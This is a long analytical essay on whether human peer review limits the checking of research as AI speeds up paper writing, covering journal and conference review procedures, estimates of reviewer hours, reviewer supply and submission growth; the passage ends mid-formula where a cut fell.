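# Human Peer Review as a Limit on Checking Research: Capacity, Reliability and Scale

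## What peer review does, and the argument that it is a bottleneck

In peer review, other researchers in the same field check a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. These reviewers, also known by the older word "referees", are usually unpaid. Nearly all journals now rely on peer review, and people outside research often take "peer-reviewed" to mean "trustworthy". AI systems now help researchers write papers much faster, and some authors have concluded that reviewing will become the step that holds science back. Judging that claim requires knowing what reviewers do and don't do with a paper.

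### One paper's route through a journal

When a journal receives a paper, its staff check that the submission is complete, and an editor then reads it and decides whether to send it to reviewers. At *Nature*, in-house editors with research experience weigh how new the result is and how well the evidence supports it, according to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* by the journal's editor-in-chief (Skipper, 2021). A rejection at this stage is called a desk rejection, and it takes up no reviewer time.

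Once a paper passes the editor's initial screening, the editor invites researchers who know the subject or the methods to review it, and any of them may decline. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and many other journals, states in its *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* that editors should obtain at least two reviewers for a paper that reports new research. In small or very new fields, an editor who cannot find two may act as the second reviewer or decide on a single report. *Nature* typically uses two or three reviewers, and more when a paper spans several disciplines, because the editors want someone to cover each of the methods.

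Each reviewer reads the paper and writes a report. Springer Nature asks its reviewers whether the paper has flaws that should prevent publication, whether the results are original, whether the statistical tests are appropriate, and whether the authors describe their data and methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the result. It also asks them to name any part of the paper they could not assess. Most journals keep the reviewers' names from the authors.

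The editor then decides. The reports do not bind the editor, and one serious objection from one reviewer can be enough for a rejection. BMC's *Editorial process after submission* gives the usual options: accept the paper as it stands, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If the editor asks for revisions, the authors rewrite the paper, sometimes with new analyses. The editor may then send the new version back to the reviewers, who sometimes raise new questions. Papers at the *Nature* journals typically go through several such rounds.

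Authors often submit a rejected paper to another journal. Springer Nature asks reviewers who recommend rejection to explain the main weaknesses, so that the authors can prepare the paper for a different journal. The process then starts again with a new editor and usually new reviewers, so one paper can count as several submissions and require several sets of reports. In the meantime, the authors may have posted it online as a preprint, which anyone can read before, or without, peer review.

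### How a large conference differs

In computer science, especially machine learning, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review papers differently from journals. All authors submit by one deadline, and all reviewers work to one calendar. The debate most often concerns two conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS (2026) scheduled four weeks for reviews, from 29 May to 25 June, and a week in July for emergency reviews.

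Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and a matching system uses the bids to assign them. Conferences have usually aimed for about three reviewers per paper. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 valid submissions, or about four reviews per paper. An area chair oversees a group of papers, summarises the reviews and recommends a decision on each paper. How area chairs turn reviews into a verdict "largely determines our program", according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026). Senior area chairs compare recommendations across area chairs, and the programme chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decisions.

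Authors get one chance to respond to reviews. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook allows them up to 10,000 characters in reply to each review, but no revised paper. If a paper needs another two months of work, its authors have to try the next conference. In 2025, some authors complained that area chairs had raised new objections which they had no opportunity to rebut. The chairs replied in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that a fair right of reply would have added weeks to the schedule and derailed the planning of the conference.

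Acceptance rates at these conferences are steady, and researchers often assume that they are fixed. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.52%, which the chairs called on par with previous years. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions in 2026, or 39% of the papers that reached a decision, after authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers desk-rejected 779. The NeurIPS chairs deny that they work to a quota. They say that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and the conference tells its reviewers that they need not match the acceptance rate. However, leimao (2025), an area chair, reported in *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* that the programme chairs had rejected papers the area chair had recommended, after the senior area chairs had ranked the papers against one another. Ranking does not prove that there is a quota, but it makes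 a paper's acceptance depend partly on the other submissions that year.

### Four jobs in one procedure

Journals and conferences use peer review to do four things. It selects which papers to publish. It certifies them, so a reader who cannot judge the work can take publication as a sign that independent experts have judged it. It improves papers, because authors act on the reviewers' reports. And it catches errors, such as a gap in a proof or the wrong statistical test.

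These jobs overlap, but a review can do one of them well and fail at another. *Nature* selects for outstanding importance and interest to readers from many disciplines, so it may reject a paper that is entirely correct. A review may greatly improve a paper's writing but miss an error in its central calculation. Certification depends most on catching errors, and the rules for this are probably looser than many readers suppose. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors put their code and data. Its review form also allows reviewers to rate their confidence 3 out of 5, "fairly confident", without having checked the mathematics carefully. All of a paper's reviewers can therefore follow the rules and recommend acceptance without any of them checking its proofs line by line.

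Peer review took on these jobs at different times. *Peer Review* (Baldwin, 2020), a short history, traces the popular story that Henry Oldenburg invented the practice in 1665, when he launched the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, to a 1971 sociology article that misread or misdated some of his letters. Something closer to modern peer review began in the 1830s, when the Royal Society started to ask two Fellows for a written report on a submission. The first pair disagreed so sharply that they had trouble drafting a report both would sign. In the 1840s, referees advised the editor on whether a paper might embarrass the society, and editors did not necessarily expect them to judge whether it was true. Later in the century, as complaints about bad papers grew, scientists began to see the referee as a gatekeeper for the literature as a whole.

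Before the Second World War, a journal could do without outside referees and not harm its reputation, and *Nature* made refereeing systematic only in 1973, as Baldwin noted in an interview, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018). Two pressures then made the practice common. Editors who had judged papers on their own could no longer keep up. Alexander Gutman of the *American Journal of Medicine* decided almost everything himself after 1946, but by the 1960s he was sending papers out. In the United States, meanwhile, members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation's grants, and scientists defended their independence by insisting that only expert peers could tell good science from bad. By the 1990s few journals anywhere did without outside referees. Routine refereeing was thus partly a response to an earlier shortage of editors' time, and it has served as a certificate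 of sound science for only about fifty years. Baldwin thinks researchers now ask too much of it.

### The argument

The worry about AI and peer review is mainly about certifying research and catching errors. If reviewers lacked time only for selecting papers, editors could select them in some less time-consuming way, and readers could still trust what they read. The full argument has four premises.

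1. Independent experts need to check a research claim before other people rely on it, and peer review is where this happens.
2. The checking takes expert time, and nobody can expand the supply of expert time quickly.
3. AI raises the output of research much faster than that supply grows.
4. Nothing else can do the checking as well.

It follows that a growing share of research will go unchecked, or that reviewers will check it less well.

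The "or" in the conclusion comes from simple division. Reviewer capacity is the number of people in the pool, times the share of invitations they accept, times the hours each of them gives. Divide it by the number of submissions and the result is the reviewing time available for each submission:

hours per submission = (people × share who accept × hours each) ÷ submissions

If submissions double while capacity stays the same, editors can either send half the share of submissions to reviewers or accept reports that reviewers spend half as long on. Readers can see the first change in desk rejections and in preprints that never reach a journal. Thinner reports are much harder to notice, because the published paper is still labelled peer-reviewed. This arithmetic uses only premises 2 and 3, and alone it shows only that reviewers will be busy. Premises 1 and 4 are needed to get from a shortage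 of reviewing hours to a shortage of research that people can rely on, which is known in the literature as a verification bottleneck.

People who build and use AI systems for research make the argument most directly. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) collected case studies in which researchers worked with Google's Gemini models on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. They warn that if researchers can produce technically dense papers in a fraction of the usual time, scientific progress will be limited entirely by checking ideas, no longer by coming up with them. They describe human peer review as already strained and unequipped for the influx. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) also contrasts manuscripts produced at machine speed with evaluation at the speed of experts, and the introduction to *On the limits and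 opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) contrasts a historic rise in scientific output with slower growth in the pool of qualified reviewers.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), a position paper, uses the strongest language, presenting the collapse of reviewing as a mathematical inevitability. This result comes from a model in which the rate of new claims rises while human reviewing capacity stays fixed, so it is only as strong as the assumption of fixed capacity. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, also reaches a pessimistic result, using an economic model in which reviewers choose how much time to give. In the model, when papers are easier to produce, editors find it harder to tell strong work from weak, more scrutiny goes to weak papers, and reviewers respond by offering less time. Achim uses "verification bottleneck" more narrowly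 than usual, to mean the point at which verified knowledge stops growing and may decline.

Several of these authors do not accept premise 4, or at least do not expect it to remain true. Woodruff and colleagues want journals to use the same AI tools to evaluate papers, and the position paper calls for AI systems that rerun code and repeat experiments with different random seeds. They treat the first three premises as a reason to bring AI into reviewing, and think the pessimistic conclusion applies only if journals continue to rely on people alone. However, *Managing Verification Debt* raises the objection that agreement among models is not independent evidence, so AI reviews of AI-written claims may circulate errors without checking anything. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had forty-five scientists score human and AI reviews, and concluded that current AI reviewers could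 complement human ones but should not replace them.

Each premise is open to doubt. Against premise 1, science worked for centuries without routine refereeing, and researchers test many claims by trying to build on them. The problem described in premise 2 may be reluctance rather than a shortage of reviewers, since Achim notes that total capacity depends on the size of the pool as well as on how many invitations people accept. Against premise 3, more manuscripts may not mean many more claims that anyone wants to rely on, and editors can reject weak papers without using a reviewer's time. Premise 4 is challenged by cases such as one that Woodruff and colleagues report, in which a Gemini model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that the first human readers had missed.

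## How much labour peer review takes and who supplies it

Knowing how many hours reviewers already spend on journal and conference papers would help in judging whether their time is running out, but nobody records those hours. Every published total starts from a count of articles and adds assumptions about how much reviewing was done, including reviews of rejected papers.

### The hours behind the journals

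Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how much time reviewers gave to journals in 2020. They started from the 4,701,988 articles listed for that year in Dimensions, a database that covers about 87,000 journals. They then worked backwards to the number of reviews:

1. Journals accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers. The 4.7 million published articles are therefore 55% of all reviewed submissions, and the other 45% are 3,847,081 rejected submissions.
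2. An accepted paper gets three reviews, two in the first round and one in the second. A rejected paper gets two. That makes 4,701,988 × 3 + 3,847,081 × 2 = 21,800,126 reviews.
3. A review takes six hours, so the total is about 131 million hours.

Aczel and colleagues convert this to almost 15,000 years by counting 24 hours of work a day. At 1,767 hours a year, their figure for an American worker, it is a year's full-time work for about 74,000 people.

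Only the number of articles comes from a database. The 55% and the numbers of reviews per paper come from *Global State of Peer Review 2018* (2018), a report by Publons, a service on which researchers log the reviews they write. Publons said it had based them on "general knowledge of the industry but no specific data". Aczel and colleagues checked the 55% with a rough breakdown of 100 submissions, in which editors desk-reject 45, reject 25 after review and accept 30, or 55% of those reviewed. They got the 30 by extending a decline in acceptance rates that their sources had followed only to 2011, and chose the 45 from a handful of published values. PLOS ONE editors desk-reject about a quarter of submissions. If other journals did the same and still accepted 30 of every 100 submissions, they would accept only 40% of the papers they sent to reviewers.

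The six hours rests on what reviewers say about themselves. A 2009 survey of 3,597 reviewers found an average of six hours for their latest review, a 2008 survey found 8.5, and Publons found a median of five. Aczel and colleagues chose six partly because people tend to overestimate how long they work. The whole estimate fits on one line, where a is the share of reviewed papers that journals accept and h is the hours per review:

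hours = articles × (3 + 2 × (1 − a) ÷ a) × h

Changing a and h within a plausible range gives these totals, in millions of hours:

| Share accepted after review | 5 hours per review | 6 hours | 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 141 | 169 | 240 |
| 55% | 109 | 131 | 185 |
| 70% | 91 | 109 | 154 |

The total is proportional to the hours per review. It is less sensitive to the acceptance rate, because each published article needs its three reviews whatever the rate is. Aczel and colleagues believe their figure is too low, since it leaves out editors' time, conference papers and journals that Dimensions doesn't cover. It could also be too high, because second-round reviews probably take less than six hours and Dimensions probably lists some articles that no outside reviewer saw.

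Clarivate, the parent company of Publons, put the yearly total at about 68.5 million hours, which is Publons' 13.7 million reviews for 2016 times its median of five hours. The gap between this and the 2020 estimate comes from differences in method, not from a doubling of reviewing. Publons counted the 2.9 million articles in Web of Science, a much more selective database than Dimensions, and used a shorter time per review. Using a median also makes the total too low if a few reviews take very long, because the median doesn't reflect how long they take.

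*The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that peer review took 63.4 million hours in biomedicine alone in 2015. Its model implies about eight reviews per published article, compared with fewer than five in the calculation for 2020, mainly because it assumes 2.5 reviewers per round and a second round for 90% of reviewed submissions. Biomedicine produced about 44% of the world's papers in 2015, so if other fields reviewed as heavily, the total that year would have been about 144 million hours. The evidence supports only a rough estimate for all fields, somewhere above 100 million hours a year.

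Aczel and colleagues also estimated the monetary value of reviewers' time. They calculated an hourly wage by averaging the salaries of a postdoc and a full professor and dividing by annual working hours, and they assumed that each country's share of reviews equals its share of articles.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc salary | $65,000 | $68,174 | $39,692 |
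| Professor salary | $179,736 | $76,428 | $116,731 |
| Working hours a year | 1,767 | 2,174 | 1,367 |
| Value of an hour | $69.25 | $33.26 | $57.21 |
| Reviews in 2020 | 3.64 million | 3.14 million | 1.14 million |
| Value of reviewing time | $1.51 billion | $627 million | $391 million |

The Chinese column is the least reliable. It has postdocs earning more in China than in the United States, and Aczel and colleagues themselves doubt the Chinese salaries. The split by country is also doubtful. According to Publons, American researchers wrote 32.9% of reviews and 25.4% of articles, while Chinese researchers wrote 8.8% and 13.8%. The American value is therefore probably too low and the Chinese one too high. Publishers pay almost none of the cost. Universities and research institutes mostly cover it through salaries, or researchers review in the evenings on their own time.

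### The hours behind one conference

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, made a similar calculation for NeurIPS, which received 30,709 submissions in 2026. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, that is about 92,000 reviews and 184,000 hours, or 92 people working full time for a year. About three-quarters of those hours went to rejected papers. If NeurIPS collected four reviews per paper, as ICLR did in 2026, the total would be about 246,000 hours.

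Arbuzov and colleagues use two hours as a working figure for a review done properly, but they did not measure it. Aczel and colleagues used six hours, which would bring the NeurIPS total to about 553,000 hours.

Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in the work. Journal reviewers in the surveys came from many fields, and some had long manuscripts to read. A conference paper is usually short, and its reviewers may skip the supplementary material and don't see a revised version. Conference reviewers also have several papers to read in a few weeks. ICLR's reviewers wrote 4.2 reviews each on average, which is about 8 hours at two hours a review and 25 hours at six. The rest comes from how people arrived at the numbers. Journal reviewers were recalling their own effort and may have overestimated it, while Arbuzov and colleagues needed a round figure for a simulation.

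A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper can't check as much of it as one who spends six, so a lower estimate of hours per review also implies less thorough checking. If two hours is closer to the truth for machine learning, conferences in the field have coped with their volume of submissions partly by asking for less checking per paper.

### A small group does most of the reviewing

Reviewers share this work very unevenly. Publons found that about 10% of the reviewers on its platform had written about 50% of the reviews, so reviewers in the busiest tenth wrote on average nine times as many reviews as the rest. Publons measured this inequality with a Lorenz curve, which ranks reviewers from least to most active and shows the share of all reviews written by each share of reviewers. The coefficient calculated from this curve is 0 if everyone writes the same number of reviews and 1 if one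 person writes them all. It was about 0.60 for reviewers in established research countries and 0.64 for those in emerging ones.

These figures cover only people who had logged at least one review. They leave out researchers who never review, so the work is even more concentrated among researchers as a whole. On the other hand, keen reviewers may be more likely to join a platform that gives them credit.

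Kovanis and colleagues tried to include people who never review in their estimate. They first estimated demand from the 1.1 million articles that MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical journals, listed for 2015. They used a survey of researchers to estimate how many times authors had submitted each paper before a journal accepted it. They assumed that editors reject a quarter of submissions without review and that a fifth of papers are never published. This gave 9.0 million reviews, which would require 1.8 million reviewers if they reviewed at the same rate as Publons users.

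They then estimated supply by counting authors, since editors usually invite people who have published. Counting every co-author of a 2015 article gave 6.4 million potential reviewers, 249% more than needed. Counting only first and last authors, who usually have the most responsibility for a paper, gave 2.1 million, or 15% more than needed. Depending on the definition of a potential reviewer, 20% of researchers wrote between 69% and 94% of the reviews. The range is wide because a broader definition includes more people who review nothing. Among people who did review, 70% spent 1% or less of their research time on it, but 5% spent at least 13%, or about six weeks of full-time work a year. The busiest 5% supplied 18.9 million of the 63.4 million hours.

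Kovanis and colleagues conclude that the volume of reviewing is sustainable. I would put it more cautiously,

 because their surplus consists of people who could in principle review. The model has no information on whether those people know the right subject, or would agree if an editor asked. The surplus is also thin under the strictest definition: with Publons' data for 2014 in place of 2015, it falls from 15% to 0.5%.

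Journal records show a similar imbalance without relying on a model. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the reviews each researcher wrote for four British ecology journals from 2003 to 2010 with the reviews their own submissions required. The two did not balance for 64% of researchers. Depending on the assumptions, 20% to 52% wrote less than half as many reviews as their submissions required, and 12% to 44% wrote more than twice as many. Some who seemed to review too little may have reviewed for other journals, which these records don't cover.

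### More reviewers, fewer acceptances

The best recent data on recruitment come from ScholarOne, the software that many journals use to receive submissions and invite reviewers. It handles roughly one in four scholarly articles worldwide, according to its owner, Silverchair (2026). ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of invitations more than doubled, and the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, according to *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), from the US standards body NISO. At those rates, editors needed about 2.3 invitations for each acceptance in 2018 and about 4.5 in 2024.

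Editors struggle more to recruit reviewers even though the pool has grown. If editors had sent 100 invitations in 2018 and 200 in 2024, reviewers would have accepted 43 of the first group and 44 of the second, so the number of reviews they agreed to write would have hardly changed. Because the pool grew by 54%, the average member would have received about 30% more invitations and agreed to about a third fewer reviews. This calculation is rough, because the pool figure covers one more year than the acceptance figure and invitations somewhat more than doubled.

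The acceptance rate for review invitations can fall even when people are as willing to review as before. Someone with time for four reviews a year will accept half of eight invitations but only a quarter of sixteen. Editors who expect refusals send more invitations, which lowers the rate further.

The decline also began long before AI could write papers. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Publons, also using ScholarOne data, found that editors needed 1.94 invitations per review in 2013 and 2.38 in 2017. It projected 3.6 for 2025, and the actual figure was higher.

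### Tired, badly chosen or never asked

Many editors blame reviewer fatigue. *How peer review lost the plot* (Open Forum, 2026) reports on three academics' survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, in which 55% called finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge. Some editors had sent 30 or more invitations to secure two reviewers. Many said universities had taken reviewing out of the workload models that set how academics spend their time, so reviewers now do it on top of a full job. Publons' regional figures also fit the fatigue explanation, since researchers accepted a smaller share of invitations in regions where they already reviewed more for each paper they submitted.

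Silverchair also thinks that editors choose reviewers badly. Its summary of the 2026 report says that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and that inviting people they already have a relationship with has the highest (Silverchair, 2026). For every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who eventually decline or never answer. Poor matching is a plausible cause, since reviewers told Publons that they most often declined because the paper was outside their expertise or they were too busy with their own research. But the people an editor knows may be those who would accept an invitation from anyone, and an editor can only know so many people, so the figures don't show that better-chosen invitations would bring in many more reviews.

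Silverchair sells ScholarOne to publishers, so it has a commercial interest in saying that better systems could solve the problem. That is a reason to trust its counts more than its diagnosis. The counts match the older trend in independent journals, and the finding about relationships does little to promote reviewer-search software.

The strongest evidence of spare reviewing capacity comes from comparing regions. Publons compared eleven established research regions, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, with nine emerging ones, including China, India and Brazil. Researchers in the emerging regions produced 29% of articles but only about 19% of reviews, even though they accepted 57% of invitations, compared with 50% in the established regions. Publons attributed the gap to a lack of invitations. About 96% of the editors on its platform worked in established regions. In 38% of reviews,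 the editor and reviewer came from the same region, compared with the 14% expected if editors chose reviewers without regard to region.

The regional balance has since partly shifted. According to Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025), review output grew by 93% in South Asia and 80% in Southeast Asia between 2018 and 2024, while it fell by 5.7% in North America and 1.5% in Western Europe. This explains much of the puzzle of the growing pool, because new reviewers are joining in places where editors have fewer contacts. NISO reports that reviewers in East and Southeast Asia are still more likely to accept invitations than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

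In Publons' data for 2013 to 2017, emerging regions supplied 0.66 reviews per submission and established regions 1.95. If researchers in emerging regions had reviewed at the higher rate, the total number of reviews would have risen by a little over a third. Journals could make this gain only once, and these researchers would probably accept a smaller share of invitations as they received more. The quality of the extra reviews is also uncertain. Reviews from emerging regions averaged 250 words, against 528 elsewhere, though the gap may be due more to the difficulty of writing in English than to less careful reading.

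All three explanations can be true at once, since editors who keep inviting the same people will tire them out and leave others idle. The evidence is better for uneven demand than for a general shortage. But spare reviewers in another field or an unfamiliar country are of little use to an editor handling a specialised paper.

### When no reviewer can be found

According to the Australian editors, some journals now reject in-scope, potentially valuable papers because they can't find reviewers. Other editors told the same researchers that they reject more papers at the first screening (desk rejection) to spare their reviewers. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, and treats the rate as a rough measure of the quality of submissions. Some of the rise may instead reflect editors rationing reviewers' time.

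Authors seldom learn whether a journal rejected their paper for lack of reviewers. The bioinformatician Stephen Turner did, and he quotes the letter in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026). The journal told him that submissions had risen dramatically, that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace", and that it could not consider his paper for review. One letter doesn't show how common such rejections are. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months and was turning down more requests than ever.

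## How fast submissions are growing and how much AI contributes

The journal that rejected Turner's paper blamed a dramatic rise in submissions, and the largest publishers also report large increases. Elsevier received about 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. Achim took these figures from the companies' reports and compares them with an estimate that scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

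Growth in this century was already somewhat faster. Crossref, the agency where publishers register articles and other research outputs, had 2.28 million records for 2004 and 10.12 million for 2024, according to Dmitry Kochetkov, who studies research assessment. That is growth of about 7.7% a year, although Crossref registers more than journal articles and more publishers have joined it over time. Submissions to the two big publishers are now growing about two and a half to four times as fast as that.

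### The latest counts

| Where | Earlier count | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million (2024) | over 4.2 million (2025) | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | | 3.1 million (2025) | over 30% |
| ScholarOne journals | first quarter of 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | 33% |
| arXiv, full year | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 (2025) | 14% |
| arXiv, January to September | same months of 2025 | 270,685 (2026) | 30% |
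| NeurIPS | 21,575 (2025) | 30,709 (2026) | 42% |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027, unofficial) | about 200% |

These rows can't be added together because a paper that one journal rejects and another receives counts twice, and ScholarOne handles journals from many publishers. A publisher's total can also rise because it has launched journals or drawn authors from a rival.

Josh Dahl, who manages ScholarOne at Silverchair, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that submission growth on the platform rose from 17% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later. Submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl thinks this could mean that authors are sending low-effort, AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, but he says it also fits honest growth in fields and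 regions where authors find small journals easier to get into. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, because journals picked for low counts in one year tend to have higher counts in the next.

Dahl's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the extra papers were accepted. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on submissions grew by 43% and desk rejections by 72%, while desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Acceptances therefore grew by about 17% (1.72 × 1.69 ÷ 2.49 = 1.17), or a little over 5% a year, which is the earlier growth rate of publications. So up to 2025, editors on this platform rejected most of the additional submissions, many of them before any reviewer saw them.

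Submissions have risen faster on arXiv, the main preprint repository for physics, mathematics and computer science. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. But September 2026 was a record month, so it exaggerates the trend. Over the first nine months of 2026, arXiv received 30% more papers than in the same months of 2025, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka.

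arXiv does not peer-review papers. Volunteer moderators check only whether a submission meets its standards, and Xataka puts their number at between 150 and 300, which means at least 135 papers each in September. Some take a moment to reject. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped to run the repository, described a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of which had no text in them. But a moderator still has to open the file.

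Growth also varies by subject. Submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. In high-energy theory, a branch of physics, January submissions rose only 13%, from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026. The blog post that gives these numbers, *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first reported a near doubling. A reader then pointed out that the search had probably sorted papers by the date of their latest revision, so it counted old papers as new.

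Machine learning conferences have grown fastest. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021, and the number grew by about 24% a year up to 2025 and by 42% the following year. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, from 75,000 authors. The organisers removed papers that broke rules such as the page limit and sent 22,977 to reviewers.

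The figure for ICLR 2027 is the least certain. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a *Nature* report that submissions seemed likely to exceed 60,000, and the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gave 60,000 in a social media post. The final count of valid submissions may be lower, as it was at AAAI, but a count of 45,000 would still be more than double the previous year's.

Conference submission counts are a poor guide to how much AI writing tools contribute to growth, because these conferences are about AI. Students, companies and research money have moved into machine learning, so the field would have produced more papers even without AI writing tools.

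### Estimating AI's contribution

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and five colleagues tried to measure AI's effect on individual researchers' output. They used preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences), and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper that passed their threshold, then compared that author's output before and after that paper with the output of authors who had not passed it. AI users' output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the kind of researcher. The largest gains were among researchers in Asia, which suggests that help with writing in English explains much of the effect.

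Comparing each author with their own earlier record accounts for the possibility that prolific researchers take up new tools first. It cannot rule out that researchers turned to AI when they had several papers to write up, in which case the extra papers would have come anyway, perhaps more slowly. Authors are also counted as AI users only once they post a paper, so the start date tends to fall in a productive period. The detection method instead pushes the estimate down, since authors who use AI and then rewrite its text may end up in the comparison group and make the two groups look more alike.

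An estimate for individual users also has to be converted into one for the whole literature. If AI users write as many papers as other people to begin with, total output grows by roughly

growth in output = share of authors who start using AI × average gain per user

If half of all authors started using AI and each produced 24% to 89% more papers, the total would rise by 12% to 45%. arXiv's monthly submissions rose by 96% between September 2024 and September 2026. Even if every author had started using AI in those two years and produced 89% more papers, the total would have risen by only 89%. Either the tools of 2026 raise output more than the earlier ones that Kusumegi's team studied, or much of the growth has other causes, such as new authors.

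There is some evidence that AI has stronger effects for a few people. Boboris writes that repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author, which growth in the number of researchers would not produce. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers. We can learn little about authors like these from an average over all AI users. Most users probably gain less, partly because they spend some of the time AI saves on checking its output. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time on checking.

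Another way to estimate AI's share is to extend the old trend. arXiv's September submissions grew by about 9.6% a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, they would have reached about 24,700 in September 2026, some 15,700 below the actual figure. The excess is 39% of that month's submissions. This is only a guess at AI's contribution, because the excess also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2024, and AI had already raised the 2024 figure by an unknown amount.

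A task force at the management journal *Organization Science* examined 6,957 submissions to the journal. Its findings, which Kochetkov summarises, appeared in the 2026 editorial *More Versus Better*. The task force linked the arrival of language models to a 42% rise in submissions, and the added papers were harder to read and used more jargon. Editors desk-rejected manuscripts with extensive AI text at about twice the rate of others, and papers with more than 70% AI text almost never reached the revision stage.

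The 42% rise is weak evidence that AI caused the journal's growth. A single journal offers no comparison group unaffected by AI, and decisions across ScholarOne rose by a similar 43% between 2022 and 2025, so the journal's growth may have been ordinary. Detecting AI text in a submission doesn't show that AI led to the submission either, because the author might have written the same paper without help. The findings on editorial decisions are more informative. Papers with the most AI text did badly with editors who knew the field, although detection software makes mistakes and editors may have reacted to the style as well as the substance. Heavily AI-written papers at this journal therefore took up a good deal of editors' time but less of reviewers' time.

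### Other reasons for more submissions

Universities and funders rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish long before chatbots, so this incentive alone can't explain a sudden acceleration in submissions. But it determines how researchers use a tool that makes papers easier to produce. Dahl thinks that funding instability and insecure jobs have strengthened the incentive. He also compares AI with paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or low-quality papers. A researcher who hires a paper mill has to find a seller, pay, and knowingly break the rules. Someone who lets a chatbot draft a manuscript can easily believe that the research is still their own work, so many more people will do it.

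Many open-access journals charge authors a fee for each article they publish, so publishers earn more by accepting more papers. Kochetkov reports that over 70% of the yearly growth in published articles came from a few large publishers, with 27% from MDPI alone. These figures count published articles rather than submissions, and they show where the growth occurred more clearly than why. Still, extra journals with space to fill make it more worthwhile to submit a weak paper.

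Research has also grown in more countries. Mainland Chinese institutions appeared on 43.7% of the 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and American ones on 31.9%, the first time China had led, according to one analysis reported in the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*. This growth brings new reviewers as well as new authors, which is less true when the same authors write more papers.

Formulaic papers built on public health datasets are harder to attribute to one cause. The best-known dataset is NHANES, an American survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and whose data anyone can download. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues, writing in *PLOS Biology* in 2025, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as one nutrient, to a single health condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from January to early October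 2024.

The method is easy to repeat. Pairing each of 100 factors with each of 50 conditions gives 5,000 possible papers. If none of the links were real, about 250 would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, and an author could submit only those for publication. Suchak's team found that the papers often failed to correct for such false positives, and that some used only certain years of the data without a clear reason. Paper mills could write such papers from templates without AI. But AI speeds up both the analysis and the writing, and the dataset was public for years before the surge began.

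arXiv's moderators describe similar patterns in other fields. They see more thin papers of narrow scope, more studies that authors have cut into several articles, and more dense AI-written papers, according to Gault. In computer science they faced so many review articles and position papers, many of them AI-generated, that arXiv began to ask for proof that a journal or conference had already accepted them, as The Decoder reported.

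Repeat submission is the one rival cause that can speed up by itself. Suppose that journals accept a share a of submissions and that authors resubmit a share r of rejected papers. After each submission the chance of another is r × (1 − a), so on average

submissions per paper = 1 ÷ (1 − r × (1 − a))

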